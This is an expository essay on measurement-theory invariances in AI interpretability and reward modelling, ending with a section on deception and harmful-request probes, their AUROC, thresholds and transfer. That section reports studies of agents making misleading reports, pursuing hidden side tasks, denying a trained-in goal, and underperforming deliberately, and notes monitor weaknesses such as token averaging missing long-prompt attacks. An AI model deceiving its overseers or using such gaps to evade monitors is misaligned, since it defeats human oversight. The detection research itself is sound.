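# Which transformations leave claims about AI representations and rewards true

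## What it means for a claim to hold only up to a transformation

Some statements about temperature are true in Celsius but false in Fahrenheit. If one pan of water is at 60 degrees Celsius and another is at 30, the first reading is twice the second. The conversion formula, °F = 9/5 × °C + 32, turns these readings into 140 and 86, and 140 is only about 1.63 times 86. So "twice as hot" is true only in Celsius, while "hotter" is true on both scales. Comparisons between changes also hold on both scales. If a pan warms from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius and then from 20 to 40, the second rise is twice the first. In Fahrenheit the readings are 50, 68 and 104, which give rises of 18 and 36, again a factor of two.

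A researcher may report that a language model represents the population of a city, that two models represent the world alike, or that a scoring model rates one answer far above another. The evidence often fits many descriptions equally well, and the descriptions differ by a transformation, such as a shift of all the numbers, a stretch, a rotation, or sometimes something much more complicated. The claim then holds only *up to* that family of transformations, meaning that the evidence supports only what they leave unchanged. The rest depends on the choice of description, just as the position of zero on a temperature scale depends on the choice of Celsius.

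### Scale types and the test for meaningful statements

The standard vocabulary comes from psychology. Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, classified scales by which transformations of their numbers leave them fit for their purpose. A *nominal* scale uses numbers only as labels, like those on football shirts. An *ordinal* scale records only order, so any transformation that preserves order is allowed. Stevens's example is the hardness scale for minerals. An *interval* scale allows multiplying by a positive constant and adding any constant, which is how Celsius is converted to Fahrenheit. A *ratio* scale, such as length or mass, has a real zero and allows only multiplication by a positive constant. Temperature also has a ratio scale, Kelvin, on which a pan at 60 degrees Celsius is about 10 percent hotter than one at 30.

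Perrier (2025), in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, sorts AI measurements the same way. A leaderboard is ordinal because it ranks model A above model B without measuring the gap between them. Training time, energy use and parameter counts are on ratio scales. Perrier places a hypothetical capability score between these two types. The score would come from item response theory, a statistical method that estimates ability from a pattern of right and wrong answers. Differences between scores would be meaningful, but the zero would be arbitrary.

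Suppes and Zinnes (1963), in *Basic Measurement Theory*, call a numerical statement meaningful if every permitted transformation of its numbers leaves its truth value unchanged. On an interval scale, "twice as hot" is not meaningful, but "the second rise in temperature was twice the first" is, because the shift cancels in each difference and the multiplier cancels in the ratio.

The test allows some claims that involve adding temperatures and rules out others, so one has to apply it to the whole sentence. Suppes and Zinnes show that "the average January maximum exceeds the average February maximum" passes on an interval scale, since a shift adds the same constant to both averages. "Monday's maximum plus Tuesday's exceeds Wednesday's" fails, since a shift adds the constant twice on one side and once on the other.

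"Meaningless" is a technical term here. A meaningless statement can be made true or false by naming the scale, as in "today's maximum is 1.10 times yesterday's in Fahrenheit". But as Suppes and Zinnes point out, the statement then describes the weather relative to an arbitrary choice of units. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* recounts that most scientists and philosophers accepted Stevens's classification, though they later disputed its wider implications.

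### Activations, probes, steering vectors and reward models

A neural network processes its input in layers. An *activation* is the vector of numbers it computes at one layer for one input. A *representation* is the map from inputs to activations at one layer. Researchers can't record this map for every possible input, so they record it for a fixed list of inputs. In *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) store the result as a matrix with one row per input and one column per neuron.

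In many language models, an engineer can rotate the activations, adjust the neighbouring weights to compensate, and get exactly the same outputs, so the columns of that matrix need not be natural units of description. Karasan (2026), in *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations*, used such rotations to test a common statistic, the number of directions in which activations vary more than one would expect from shuffled data. In one controlled comparison, the rotation changed that number in 1,141 of 1,200 text contexts, although the models still computed the same function. The number changed because the method shuffles each column separately, which makes its baseline depend on the axes the columns follow. The number therefore partly reflects the choice of axes and not only what the model computes, much as a ratio of Celsius readings depends on where the scale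 places zero.

A *probe* is a small model that researchers train to predict some property from activations, such as whether a statement is true or whether the model is about to refuse a request. Most probes are linear, like those in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016). A linear probe multiplies each coordinate of the activation by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant, the bias. This gives a *readout*, a single number computed from an activation. People often conclude more from a good probe than it supports. According to Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, accurately predicting refusals from a layer's activations justifies the conclusion that refusal is decodable from that layer, but does not yet justify the conclusion that the model represents refusal there or that the layer computes it.

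A *steering vector* is a vector that researchers add to a model's activations to change what the model does. They often compute it by taking the average activation on prompts that show some trait and subtracting the average on prompts that don't. Unlike probing, steering changes the model's computation.

A *reward model* scores responses. Developers train it on human or AI judgements, often choices between two responses to the same prompt, and then use the scores to train another model or to pick among its answers. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) stress that several reward functions, or ways of assigning scores, can fit the same data equally well even when the data are unlimited.

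### Maps on numbers and maps on vectors

Some transformations act on a single number, such as a probe's score or a reward, and others act on whole activation vectors. The two kinds are easy to confuse, partly because they share names. Stevens, like Suppes and Zinnes, uses "similarity" for multiplying a number by a positive constant, whereas a similarity transformation of activations can also include rotations and shifts. Stevens uses "general linear group" for transformations of the form *ax* + *b*, but in work on neural networks the phrase means all invertible matrices.

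For single numbers:

| Map | Formula | Keeps | Loses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shift | *x* + *b* | every gap | the zero, and so ratios |
| Positive scaling | *ax*, with *a* > 0 | the zero and all ratios | the unit |
| Positive affine map | *ax* + *b*, with *a* > 0 | order and ratios of gaps | the zero and the unit |
| Increasing map | any order-keeping function | order, and so medians | the relative size of gaps |

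For activation vectors:

| Map | What it does | Keeps | Loses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Isometry | rotates or reflects, then shifts | distances, and angles between displacements | the origin and the axes |
| Similarity transformation | the same, plus uniform rescaling | angles between displacements, ratios of distances | absolute lengths |
| Invertible affine map | applies a reversible matrix, then shifts | straight lines, parallels, the dimension of subspaces | angles and lengths |
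| Arbitrary invertible map | any reversible function | information | everything about shape |

An invertible *linear* map is an invertible affine map without the shift, so it also keeps the origin fixed. Each row of the vector table includes all the maps in the rows above it. Claims are harder to sustain further down the table because a larger family of transformations leaves fewer quantities unchanged, as Yao, Li and Liu (2026) observe in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*.

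The table specifies displacements because a displacement is the difference between two activations, so shifting both by the same vector doesn't change it. A shift can change the angle between raw activations, which is measured from the origin. For example, the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) are perpendicular, but adding (1, 1) to both gives (2, 1) and (1, 2), and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.8.

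The two kinds of map meet in the probe, which takes in a vector and puts out a number. Write the probe's score as $s = w^\top h + b$, where $h$ is the activation, $w$ the weights and $b$ the bias. Suppose an invertible affine map turns every activation into $h' = Ah + t$. Yao and colleagues give the weights and bias that undo the change:

$$w' = A^{-\top} w, \qquad b' = b - w'^\top t.$$

Substituting these gives exactly the old score on every input. For example, suppose a probe scores the activation (*x*, *y*) as *x* + *y*, and the transformation doubles the first coordinate and adds 3 to the second, giving (2*x*, *y* + 3). The rewritten probe halves the first coordinate, adds the second and subtracts 3, which gives *x* + *y* again. A probe without a bias can compensate for the matrix but generally not for the shift.

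This shows that an equivalent probe exists, but training may not find it. Many training recipes penalise large weights, and Yao and colleagues note that the usual penalty depends on lengths, so a probe trained afresh on the new activations is sure to match this equivalent probe only if the map was an isometry. If the old weights are kept instead, the result depends on the map. A uniform stretch plus a shift puts the old probe's score through a positive affine map, which preserves the order of the scores and the ratios of the gaps between them. A quarter turn of the plane makes a probe that used to compute *x* compute *y* or −*y* instead, and no adjustment of that score can recover *x*.

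Arbitrary invertible maps can break even the existence result. For example, the map (*x*, *y*) → (*x*, *y* + *x*²) is invertible, since subtracting *x*² undoes it. If three inputs have activations (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0), and only the middle one has the property of interest, a linear probe that computes *y* separates it from the other two. The map moves the activations to (−1, 1), (0, 1) and (1, 1), which puts the middle point halfway between the others. Any linear score, with or without a bias, then gives the middle point the average of the other two scores. It cannot score that point above both or below both, so no linear probe can separate it from them.

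Yet the map destroyed no information about the property and changed only how hard it is to extract. *Category learning in deep neural networks* (2025) relies on the general fact that the mutual information between a label and a vector, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other, stays the same under any reversible transformation of the vector. Ease of extraction also changes across the layers of a trained network. A layer can contain no more information about the input than the layer before it, but in the experiments reported in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, linear probes predicted labels better from deeper layers. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives a definition that fits these cases. It measures information relative to an observer with limited computing power,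 and this kind of information, unlike Shannon's, can increase through computation.

### Matching the evidence to the use

How much of this matters to a practitioner depends on what the measurement is for. For example, someone deciding which pan to take off the stove doesn't need the temperatures in Kelvin.

Given a family of transformations, an *equivalence class* is a set of descriptions that those transformations turn into one another. Evidence *identifies* a quantity *up to* the family if it settles the equivalence class but leaves open which member of the class is right. The *ambiguity* of a body of evidence is the set of transformations it cannot rule out. The *tolerance* of a use is the set of transformations that leave its result unchanged. Evidence suffices for a use when the tolerance includes the whole ambiguity, so that every description that fits the evidence equally well gives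 the same result in that use.

Skalse and colleagues write the rule for rewards. Let *f*(*R*) be the data that a reward function *R* would produce, and *g*(*R*) the thing one wants to compute from it, such as a best course of action. The data suffice if, for any two reward functions,

$$f(R_1) = f(R_2) \;\Rightarrow\; g(R_1) = g(R_2).$$

They use the same relation to rank sources of reward data by how much each leaves undetermined about the reward. The logic also applies beyond rewards. Joshi and colleagues similarly ask whether the equivalence class that an interpretability method can recover is enough for the task at hand. The test of Suppes and Zinnes is a special case in which the "use" is to decide whether a sentence is true.

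Suppose judges compare three responses, A, B and C, and always choose the better one. They prefer A to B and B to C. These comparisons alone identify the scores only up to an increasing map, so scores of 10, 6 and 0 fit them, and so do scores of 10, 4 and 0. A developer who wants to show users the best response picks A either way. But a developer who wants the higher average score can't use the order alone to choose between a system that always returns B and one that returns A half the time and C the other half. The mixed system averages 5, which is below B's 6 under the first set of scores and above B's 4 under the second. Knowing the scores up to a positive affine map would be enough to choose, because such a map preserves the order of the averages.

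More comparisons of the same kind would not help the second developer. A larger sample reduces sampling error, but the ambiguity would remain even with unlimited data. Further processing doesn't help either. Skalse and colleagues show that if an intermediate quantity is too ambiguous for some use, so is anything computed from it alone. The developer needs a different kind of evidence, such as judgements about the size of the gaps, or a different criterion for choosing between the systems.

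## Whether a model represents a number or its logarithm

Researchers disagree about how language models represent numbers. Many readers took results from linear probes to mean that a model places numbers on an evenly spaced scale. Other researchers projected activations onto a line and found roughly logarithmic spacing, with 10, 100 and 1,000 at equal intervals. Still others reported a separate circular code for each decimal digit.

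The gaps between 10, 100 and 1,000 are 90 and 900. The base-10 logarithms of these three numbers are 1, 2 and 3, which are equally spaced. The logarithm is an increasing map but not a positive affine one, so it keeps the order of the numbers but changes the ratio of the gaps.

| Statement about 10, 100 and 1,000 | Ordinary scale | Logarithmic scale |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 is the largest | true | true |
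| 100 is the median | true | true |
| The numbers are equally spaced | false | true |
| 100 is nearer to 10 than to 1,000 | true | false |
| The average sits at 100 | false (it sits at 370) | true |

The first two statements remain true under every increasing map. The other three can become false under some increasing maps, as can any statement about how much larger one number is than another. Someone who only wants to know which of two numbers a model treats as larger can therefore ignore the dispute. Similarly, an alarm that flags the highest-scoring messages needs only the order of a probe's scores.

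### What the three groups measured

The usual citation for the linear side is *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly* (Zhu, Dai and Sui, 2024). They gave three open models addition problems with numbers of 2 to 10 digits and trained a linear probe on each layer. Every probe was trained to predict the base-2 logarithm of the number, because the raw values cover too wide a range for a stable regression. The title is easy to misread because "linearly" describes the form of the probe, whose output approximates the logarithm. The experiments never compared an ordinary scale with a logarithmic one, so the linear side has less evidence than the citations suggest.

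The probes' outputs correlated strongly with the true logarithms, but at every layer fewer than half of the predictions came within 1 percent of the actual number. At the first layer, the predictions mostly followed the number of digits. Digit count is a crude logarithm, since it goes up by one each time a number grows tenfold. Such a probe would therefore produce roughly logarithmic outputs even if the network encoded only the length of a numeral.

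AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues (2025) measured spacing directly in *Number Representations in LLMs*. They collected activations for numbers clustered around powers of ten, projected them onto a line, and estimated the ratio of each gap between clusters to the one before. As in the example above, the ratio is 10 on the ordinary scale and 1 on the logarithmic scale. It doesn't depend on the line's units.

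The factor depends heavily on the choice of line. Principal component analysis, which finds the direction of greatest variation without using the numbers, gave factors between 0.54 and 1.33 across six models. Partial least squares, which finds a direction that tracks the numbers, gave factors between 1.15 and 14.87. For Mistral-7B, the factor was 1.05 with the first method and 14.87 with the second. Some of the difference may come from depth, because each method's results are from its own best-fitting layer. AlQuabeh and colleagues trust the first method more, arguing that the second pulls the spacing towards its target. But the first is biased too, since it follows whichever direction has the largest spread.

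Suppose the activation for a number *x* has two coordinates, log₁₀ *x* and *x*/100,000. Then 10, 100 and 1,000 sit at (1, 0.0001), (2, 0.001) and (3, 0.01), and the distances between neighbours are almost exactly equal. Multiplying the second coordinate by 100,000, which is an invertible linear map, moves the points to (1, 10), (2, 100) and (3, 1,000), with distances of about 90 and 900. In both layouts, one linear probe can read out *x* exactly and another can read out log *x* exactly. So finding one scale with a linear probe doesn't rule out the other, and whether the numbers are equally spaced depends on how one measures length in activation space.

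A code that represents each digit separately is neither linear nor logarithmic in the number. Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, trained probes that place each digit on a circle with ten positions, so that 9 sits next to 0. On held-out numbers up to 2,000, these probes recovered every digit correctly about 91 percent of the time in Llama 3 8B and 92 percent in Mistral 7B. Probes that placed the whole number on a single circle recovered it less than 1 percent of the time. A digit code determines the number exactly, but no single direction in it runs from small numbers to large ones. For example, if the digit circles are all the same size, 199 lies closer to 299, which differs by one step in one digit, than to 200, which differs by one step in all three.

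Levy and Geva also intervened on the digit code in Llama. Moving an activation to the opposite side of a digit's circle should change that digit by 5, for example turning 375 into 325. This produced exactly the intended number in 10 to 15 percent of cases, compared with under 1 percent for a comparable push along a linear value direction. The digit code therefore has some causal role, but the success rate is low enough that the model may also use other codes. Levy and Geva acknowledge that a model may hold several at once.

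### Distances between 26 numbers

*Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (Cacioli, 2026) is the most detailed study of how models space numbers. The main experiments used Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct. Cacioli also ran an untuned Llama for comparison and later added Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. Cacioli placed 26 numbers between 1 and 1,000 in five short sentences, such as "The number 30 is a quantity", and averaged the activations over the sentences. This gave one vector per number at each layer, and 325 pairwise distances between them. Cacioli then tested whether those distances grow with the difference between two numbers or with the difference between their logarithms.

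The logarithmic version fit best at every layer in the upper half of both main models, whether Cacioli measured distance by length or by angle. In Llama's best layers it explained 83 to 88 percent of the variation in distance, against 14 to 32 percent for the ordinary scale. A third candidate used a power of the number, where an exponent of 1 gives the ordinary scale and an exponent near 0 gives something close to a logarithm. The fitted exponent was about 0.01. Results were similar for durations and physical lengths, and also for Qwen, although Qwen's fit was weaker.

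Number length explains part of this. In Cacioli's analysis, digit count accounted for 8 to 15 percent of the variation and log-magnitude for 55 to 63 percent. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) reports that a statistical model with jumps where numbers gain a digit fit the distances better than a purely continuous one at every main layer of six language models. A smooth logarithmic curve is therefore a good approximation, but it misses these jumps.

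The comparison also included only three candidates. Cacioli concedes that any smooth increasing compression would give similar correlations, and claims only that the distances are "log-compressive". This sensible claim rules out even spacing under the two distance measures without singling out the logarithm.

Cacioli then tested whether the models' behaviour matches the layout by asking questions such as whether "three dozen" or "twenty-eight" is larger. If a model compares numbers on a logarithmic scale with constant noise, its accuracy should depend on their ratio. Llama's accuracy rose from 75 percent when the numbers differed by a factor of 1.05 to 89 percent when they differed by a factor of 3. Qwen also showed a ratio effect. Mistral's accuracy tracked the difference between the numbers more closely than their ratio, even though its distances were also logarithmic. On durations and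 lengths, Llama and Mistral performed at chance despite logarithmic distances. However, those questions mixed units such as minutes and hours, and Cacioli did not run the planned version with a single unit.

The ratio effect would also appear if the scale were linear and the noise grew in proportion to the number, a pattern psychologists call scalar variability. *Same Geometry, Opposite Noise* (2026), a follow-up on Cacioli's data, reports that transformer representations lack scalar variability, which counts against this explanation.

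The causal experiment is harder to reconcile with the distance results, because the layer with the clearest logarithmic layout was not the one that most affected the model's comparisons. Cacioli pushed activations along a "magnitude direction" while the model compared two quantities, and measured how much the probability of its answer changed, using pushes in random directions as a baseline. At layer 5 of Llama, where the logarithmic layout was fairly weak, the magnitude direction had about 4.1 times the effect of a random one. At layer 23, where the layout was clearest, it had 1.2 times the effect.

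Even the larger effect was a shift of only 2.8 percentage points. In Mistral the contrast was much smaller, 2.9 times against 2.3, although the early layer again produced the larger absolute shift. The late layers might also use magnitude in a way that pushing along one straight direction does not detect. Even a strong effect would not have shown which scale the model uses, because pushing a number "upwards" and checking whether the comparison changes tests only order.

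### Why a perfect probe fit cannot choose a scale

Cacioli obtained the magnitude direction by training a linear probe to predict the logarithm of each number. The probe fitted perfectly at every layer, but this is no evidence for a logarithmic scale.

Each activation has 4,096 coordinates, so the probe has 4,096 weights and a bias to adjust. The 26 numbers supply only 26 equations of the form

$$w^\top h_i + b = t_i,$$

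where $h_i$ is the activation for the *i*-th number and $t_i$ is the target. As long as none of the 26 activations is a weighted sum of the others, these equations have infinitely many exact solutions, whatever the targets are. The logarithms fit perfectly, and so would the numbers themselves or 26 random telephone numbers.

The same thing happens with three activations at (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), standing for 10, 100 and 1,000. The weights (10, 100, 1,000) give the numbers exactly, (1, 2, 3) give their logarithms exactly, and (2, 3, 1) fit a wrong ordering just as exactly. The points are all the same distance apart, so their layout contains no number line. Cacioli recognised this problem and checked that the main direction of variation among the 26 activations also correlated with the logarithm.

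A probe's accuracy means little unless the probe is tested on numbers that were not in its training data. In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026) trained probes on 8,000 problems and tested them on separate ones. The probes predicted the base-2 logarithms of numbers written in ordinary and scientific notation, such as 580 and 5.7 × 10². On synthetic questions, the best probe for Mistral-7B had a median error of about 2.3 percent.

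On numbers in real scientific papers, the median error rose to about 19 percent, and the share of variation explained fell from over 99 percent to 51 percent. An error of that size still gives a rough idea of magnitude, since a typical miss is about 2 for the number 10 and about 190 for the number 1,000. Yuchi and colleagues suggest that numbers in papers play many different roles, which the model may represent in different subspaces. Even within the synthetic data, a probe trained on one notation did much worse on the other. A single "magnitude direction" therefore depends partly on the text the researchers chose.

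Good held-out predictions would still not settle whether the model represents the number or its logarithm, because both can be linearly readable from the same activations, as the two-coordinate example showed. The scores for the two targets also measure different things, since errors are absolute on the ordinary scale and relative on the logarithmic one. Yuchi and colleagues, like Zhu and colleagues, chose the logarithm in advance.

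Yuchi and colleagues found that when two numbers differed by less than about 15 percent, comparing the probe's two predicted magnitudes identified the larger number no better than chance. A separate probe, trained only to tell which number was larger, generally did better and exceeded 90 percent accuracy overall. The open models themselves answered the same questions correctly only 50 to 70 percent of the time. Adding a training objective that made the order easier to read from the activations raised the models' average accuracy after fine-tuning from 91.6 to 94.8 percent. A similar objective for the magnitudes brought no gain, which the researchers attributed to the magnitudes already being accurate enough.

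### Does use fix the scale?

If layout and probe fits don't determine the scale, one could look at how the network uses the number. On this view, a stored quantity has only as much scale as later computation relies on. This is an argument rather than an experimental finding, and it works better for comparison than for addition.

Suppose a network stores each number *x* as *f*(*x*), where *f* is an increasing function. To compare *a* and *b*, it can check whether *f*(*a*) − *f*(*b*) is positive. The answer is the same for every increasing *f*, so comparison determines the scale only up to an increasing transformation.

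Addition seems to demand more. If the network adds the stored values directly, then

$$f(a) + f(b) = f(a+b)$$

must hold for all *a* and *b*, and the only increasing functions that satisfy this are multiples of *x* itself. Logarithms fail. The stored values for 10 and 100 would be 1 and 2, and their sum, 3, stands for 1,000, which is the product.

However, a network could store the logarithms *u* and *v* of two numbers *x* and *y* and compute log₁₀(10^*u* + 10^*v*), which is the logarithm of the correct sum. For every increasing *f*, some operation on *f*(*x*) and *f*(*y*) gives *f*(*x* + *y*). Addition therefore fixes the scale only if we already know how the network combines the stored values, and finding that out takes causal evidence.

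For comparison, the best such evidence comes from Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*. They asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for the larger of two two-digit numbers and swapped parts of its activations between prompts. The activations for numbers lay on a curve, but the comparison mostly relied on a single direction for each number. In their account, the model combines the two numbers $y_1$ and $y_2$ as

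$$v_1 f_1(y_1) + v_2 f_2(y_2),$$

where $v_1$ and $v_2$ are directions and the functions $f_1$ and $f_2$ may be nonlinear. A straight line in the resulting plane separates the cases where the first number is larger from those where the second is.

This fits the argument well. The line must pass through the points where the two numbers are equal, so $f_1$ and $f_2$ have to match up to a positive affine map, but their common shape need not be a logarithm or a straight line. Even the match could be rough, because the numbers in each prompt differed by at least 10. The swaps also showed that the later layers receive the order of the two numbers, not their values. When Hindupur and colleagues inserted activations from the pair (60, 10) into a run on (3, 10), the model answered 3, the number in the winning position, rather than 60.

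A network could do the comparison task using any increasing map of the numbers, provided its later weights were adjusted to match. But this trained network has a more specific scale built into its weights. Some of the neurons that carry out the comparison respond only within particular intervals of numbers. If someone applied a nonlinear increasing map to the stored values and left the later weights alone, those neurons would respond to the wrong intervals and some answers could change.

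Levy and Geva's results also cast doubt on whether every model compares numbers by comparing noisy magnitudes. They gave Llama 3 8B pairs of numbers that differed in one digit, and it made errors on 6 percent of pairs when that digit was the units, 3 percent when it was the tens and 8 percent when it was the hundreds. A model comparing noisy magnitudes should fail far more often on 121 against 122 than on 121 against 221. The two studies used different models, and Hindupur and colleagues excluded close pairs, so both accounts may be right for the cases they cover.

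The evidence on addition is worse for the argument, because the magnitude that probes find may not be what the model adds. Zhu and colleagues had Mistral-7B compute 5678 + 1234 and replaced the activation at the digit 6 with the one from a run on 9999. The answer changed from 6912 to 7212, which is 5978 + 1234, so the replacement changed only that digit's contribution, even though probes at each digit's position can read the value of the number up to that digit. If the model adds using digits, its addition isn't evidence about whether the magnitude direction is logarithmic.

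Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *The Representational Geometry of Number*, likewise found that a math-specialised Qwen model places numbers in largely separate subspaces for different tasks, although linear maps relate most of these subspaces closely. They tested only the numbers 1 to 9, where the ordinary and logarithmic scales correlate at about 0.95, so the results are weak evidence about spacing. But they suggest that the model may have no single scale on which it represents numbers.

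What a task requires is a poor guide to what a network stores, since the network may do the task badly. Comparing 110 cm with 1.2 m requires accounting for the factor of 100 between the units, so one would expect a network that does this to store at least ratios. But Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, found that two yes-or-no cues, which numeral is larger and which unit is larger, predicted Qwen3-4B-Base's preferences on metric lengths better than the true difference in log-length did. In close cases, where the model made the most mistakes, the cues explained 76 percent of the variation in preference, compared with 2 percent for the true difference.

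A direct test of scale would push activations by the same amount for numbers of different sizes. If the model's answers rise by a constant amount, the direction works like an ordinary scale for that use. If they rise by a constant factor, it works like a logarithmic one. Zhu and colleagues came close to this test when they pushed Mistral-7B's activations along the probe's direction during addition and got a larger answer in up to 73 percent of cases. But they counted any larger answer as a success, which again tests only order. In one of their examples, the answer to 2936 + 3519 went from 6455 to 12515, an increase of 6,060 or a factor of 1.94. A single example can't show whether the increase or the factor would stay the same for other numbers.

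## Safety probes: ranking, alarm thresholds and transfer to another model

Safety teams train probes to detect deception, false statements and harmful requests. Most published results for these probes are about ranking, meaning how reliably the bad cases score above the harmless ones. A team that uses a probe as an alarm also needs to set a threshold, and may later have to move the probe to a newer model. Either step can go wrong even when the ranking stays good.

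### What AUROC measures

Papers usually summarize a probe's performance with AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, often shortened to AUC. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen positive example, such as a lie, scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, such as an honest answer, with ties counted as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

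Suppose two lies score 4 and 7, and three honest answers score 1, 2 and 5. The lie scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Cubing every score gives 64 and 343 for the lies and 1, 8 and 125 for the honest answers, and the lie still scores higher in five of the six pairs. Any increasing map leaves the AUROC unchanged because it keeps the order of every pair.

AUROC also averages over all thresholds, whereas an alarm uses only one. Suppose 3 percent of honest answers score above every lie and the other 97 percent score below every lie. The AUROC is 0.97, but if the threshold is set so that fewer than 3 percent of honest answers trigger the alarm, the alarm catches no lies.

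In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) had AI agents carry out tasks in simulated email, shopping and payment apps, often under pressure that encouraged misleading reports. They replayed the transcripts through a smaller open model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and trained linear probes on its activations. On transcripts from Gemini models, the probe for outright false claims had an AUROC of 0.979. But with the alarm threshold set so that 1 percent of neutral turns crossed it, the probe caught only 7 of the 37 deceptive runs. It caught 21 at 2 percent and all 37 at 5 percent.

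Those false-alarm rates are per turn, and runs in the benchmark averaged 16 turns. If false alarms were independent, a rate of 1 percent per turn would produce at least one false alarm in about 15 percent of harmless 16-turn runs. The true figure is probably lower, since false alarms tend to cluster, but it could still be well above 1 percent.

### How well deception probes rank

The largest training set for deception probes so far, from *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026), contains 163,016 transcripts labelled by whether the model states something it believes to be false. Most are existing conversations with an added question, such as "Did you answer accurately?", and a true or false reply. The researchers trained several kinds of probe on them, including small neural networks that read many layers and tokens at once.

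The probes were tested on agents instructed to pursue a hidden side task. They reached AUROCs of 98.7 percent in SHADE-Arena and 98.0 percent in BashArena, while the best text monitors, which are language models that read the agent's actions but not its reasoning, reached 97.7 and 97.6 percent. The difference was much larger at a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. At that rate, when the agent was Qwen3.5-397B, one probe flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the side-task steps than a monitor built on Kimi K3.

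Hollinsworth and colleagues set each threshold at the 99th percentile of the scores of harmless steps. Applying an increasing map to the scores doesn't change which steps are flagged, because the percentile moves with the scores. However, they took the percentile from the test data, so the 1 percent false positive rate holds there by construction and may not hold on new data. They acknowledge that false positives could be a problem in realistic deployments.

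Their scoring method depends on the sizes of the probe's scores as well as their order. After each step, they asked the agent whether it had done anything the user did not ask for, filled in the answers "Yes" and "No" in turn, and took the difference between the probe's two scores. The subtraction cancels any bias that a particular transcript adds to both. Suppose the two answers score 1 and 3 for one step, and 5 and 6 for another. The first step has the larger difference, 2 against 1. Squaring the raw scores preserves their order but changes the differences to 8 and 11, so the second step now has the larger one.

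One of their experiments also shows that a probe can rank better than chance and still be useless as an alarm. They trained a model to steer enterprise customers towards a fictional cloud company and to deny doing so. For enterprise customers, the probe separated these denials from honest ones with an AUROC of 99.7 percent and caught 94 percent of them at a 2 percent false-alarm rate. When the system prompt described the user as a free customer, the AUROC was 75 percent, but the probe caught only 2 percent of the denials at the same false-alarm rate, no better than random flagging. The researchers suggest that the model may not "believe" it has the goal when it serves free customers.

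Rankings themselves can fail on unfamiliar data. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) used four datasets from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' 2025 study of strategic deception. They trained a linear probe for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the role-playing dataset and tested it on the other three. Its AUROC was 0.87 on a model's answers when asked to confirm what it did after trading on inside information, 0.71 on the model's reports about such trades, and 0.61 on deliberate underperformance.

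Probes trained on the three test datasets reached AUROCs of 0.87 to 0.95, so the model's activations contained the information, but the first probe had picked a direction that did not generalise. Resetting the threshold or recalibrating the scores can't fix this, because neither changes how the probe ranks the examples. Restricting the probe to 19 directions raised the AUROC on the insider-trading reports from 0.71 to 0.88, but on underperformance only to 0.66. An AI judge chose these directions without seeing any test data, because their meaning seemed likely to carry over.

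### Where to put the threshold

If someone cubes a probe's scores, an alarm threshold of 3 must become 27 to flag the same items as before. A threshold left at 3 would flag far too many. Anyone who knows how the scores were transformed can transform the threshold in the same way.

New inputs that score differently on the same scale are harder to deal with. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes for harmful requests on XSTest, a set of prompts that pairs questions like "How can I kill a Python process?" with "How can I kill a person?". A threshold that caught 90 percent of the unsafe prompts in XSTest caught only 19 to 34 percent of the toxic prompts in the OR-Bench benchmark, because those prompts scored lower. The AUROC also fell, from 0.88–0.93 to 0.67–0.84, so a new threshold would recover only part of the lost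 performance.

Developers also have to decide how many false alarms they would accept to catch one more attack. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes the work that informed Google's use of probes against cyberattack requests in Gemini. Kramár, Engels and colleagues chose the threshold that minimised a weighted average of error rates on validation data. They gave the false alarm rate on ordinary traffic a weight of 50, the rate of missed attacks a weight of 5, and the false alarm rate on harmless questions that resemble attacks a weight of 2.

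On test data, the selected probe wrongly flagged 0.7 percent of ordinary short prompts and 6.7 percent of the harmless security questions. It missed 8.6 percent of short attacks and 26 percent of attacks spread over several turns. Simpler designs had particular trouble with long prompts. A linear probe that averaged its scores over all tokens missed 99 percent of the attacks hidden in long prompts, because a few suspicious tokens barely change the average. The selected probe, which uses the highest average over any short window of tokens, missed 3 percent of those attacks.

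The way a probe combines its token scores also affects which transformations preserve its ranking of prompts. Under any increasing map, the highest token score in a prompt stays the highest, so a ranking of prompts by their highest score doesn't change. A ranking by average score can change, as in the earlier example of the three responses.

The choice of threshold matters less in a cascade, where the first classifier passes some cases to a second. Kramár and colleagues used the probe's result when its score was very low or very high, and passed the cases in between to a language model. Passing on about 8 percent of cases gave a lower error than either the probe or the language model alone, though the error bars were wide. Anthropic also uses two stages. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that Anthropic's earlier safeguard refused 0.38 percent of production traffic, and that the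 new system, which includes linear probes, refused 0.05 percent. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* explains that the first stage can tolerate more false alarms because a flagged exchange goes to a stronger classifier instead of being refused outright.

### Probabilities and sums of scores

Many probes convert their scores into probabilities. These are *calibrated* if they match the actual frequencies, so that 80 percent of the items with a probability of 0.8 are positive. Squaring all the probabilities would leave the AUROC unchanged, but those items would now have a probability of 0.64 while 80 percent of them would still be positive. A good AUROC is therefore no evidence of calibration.

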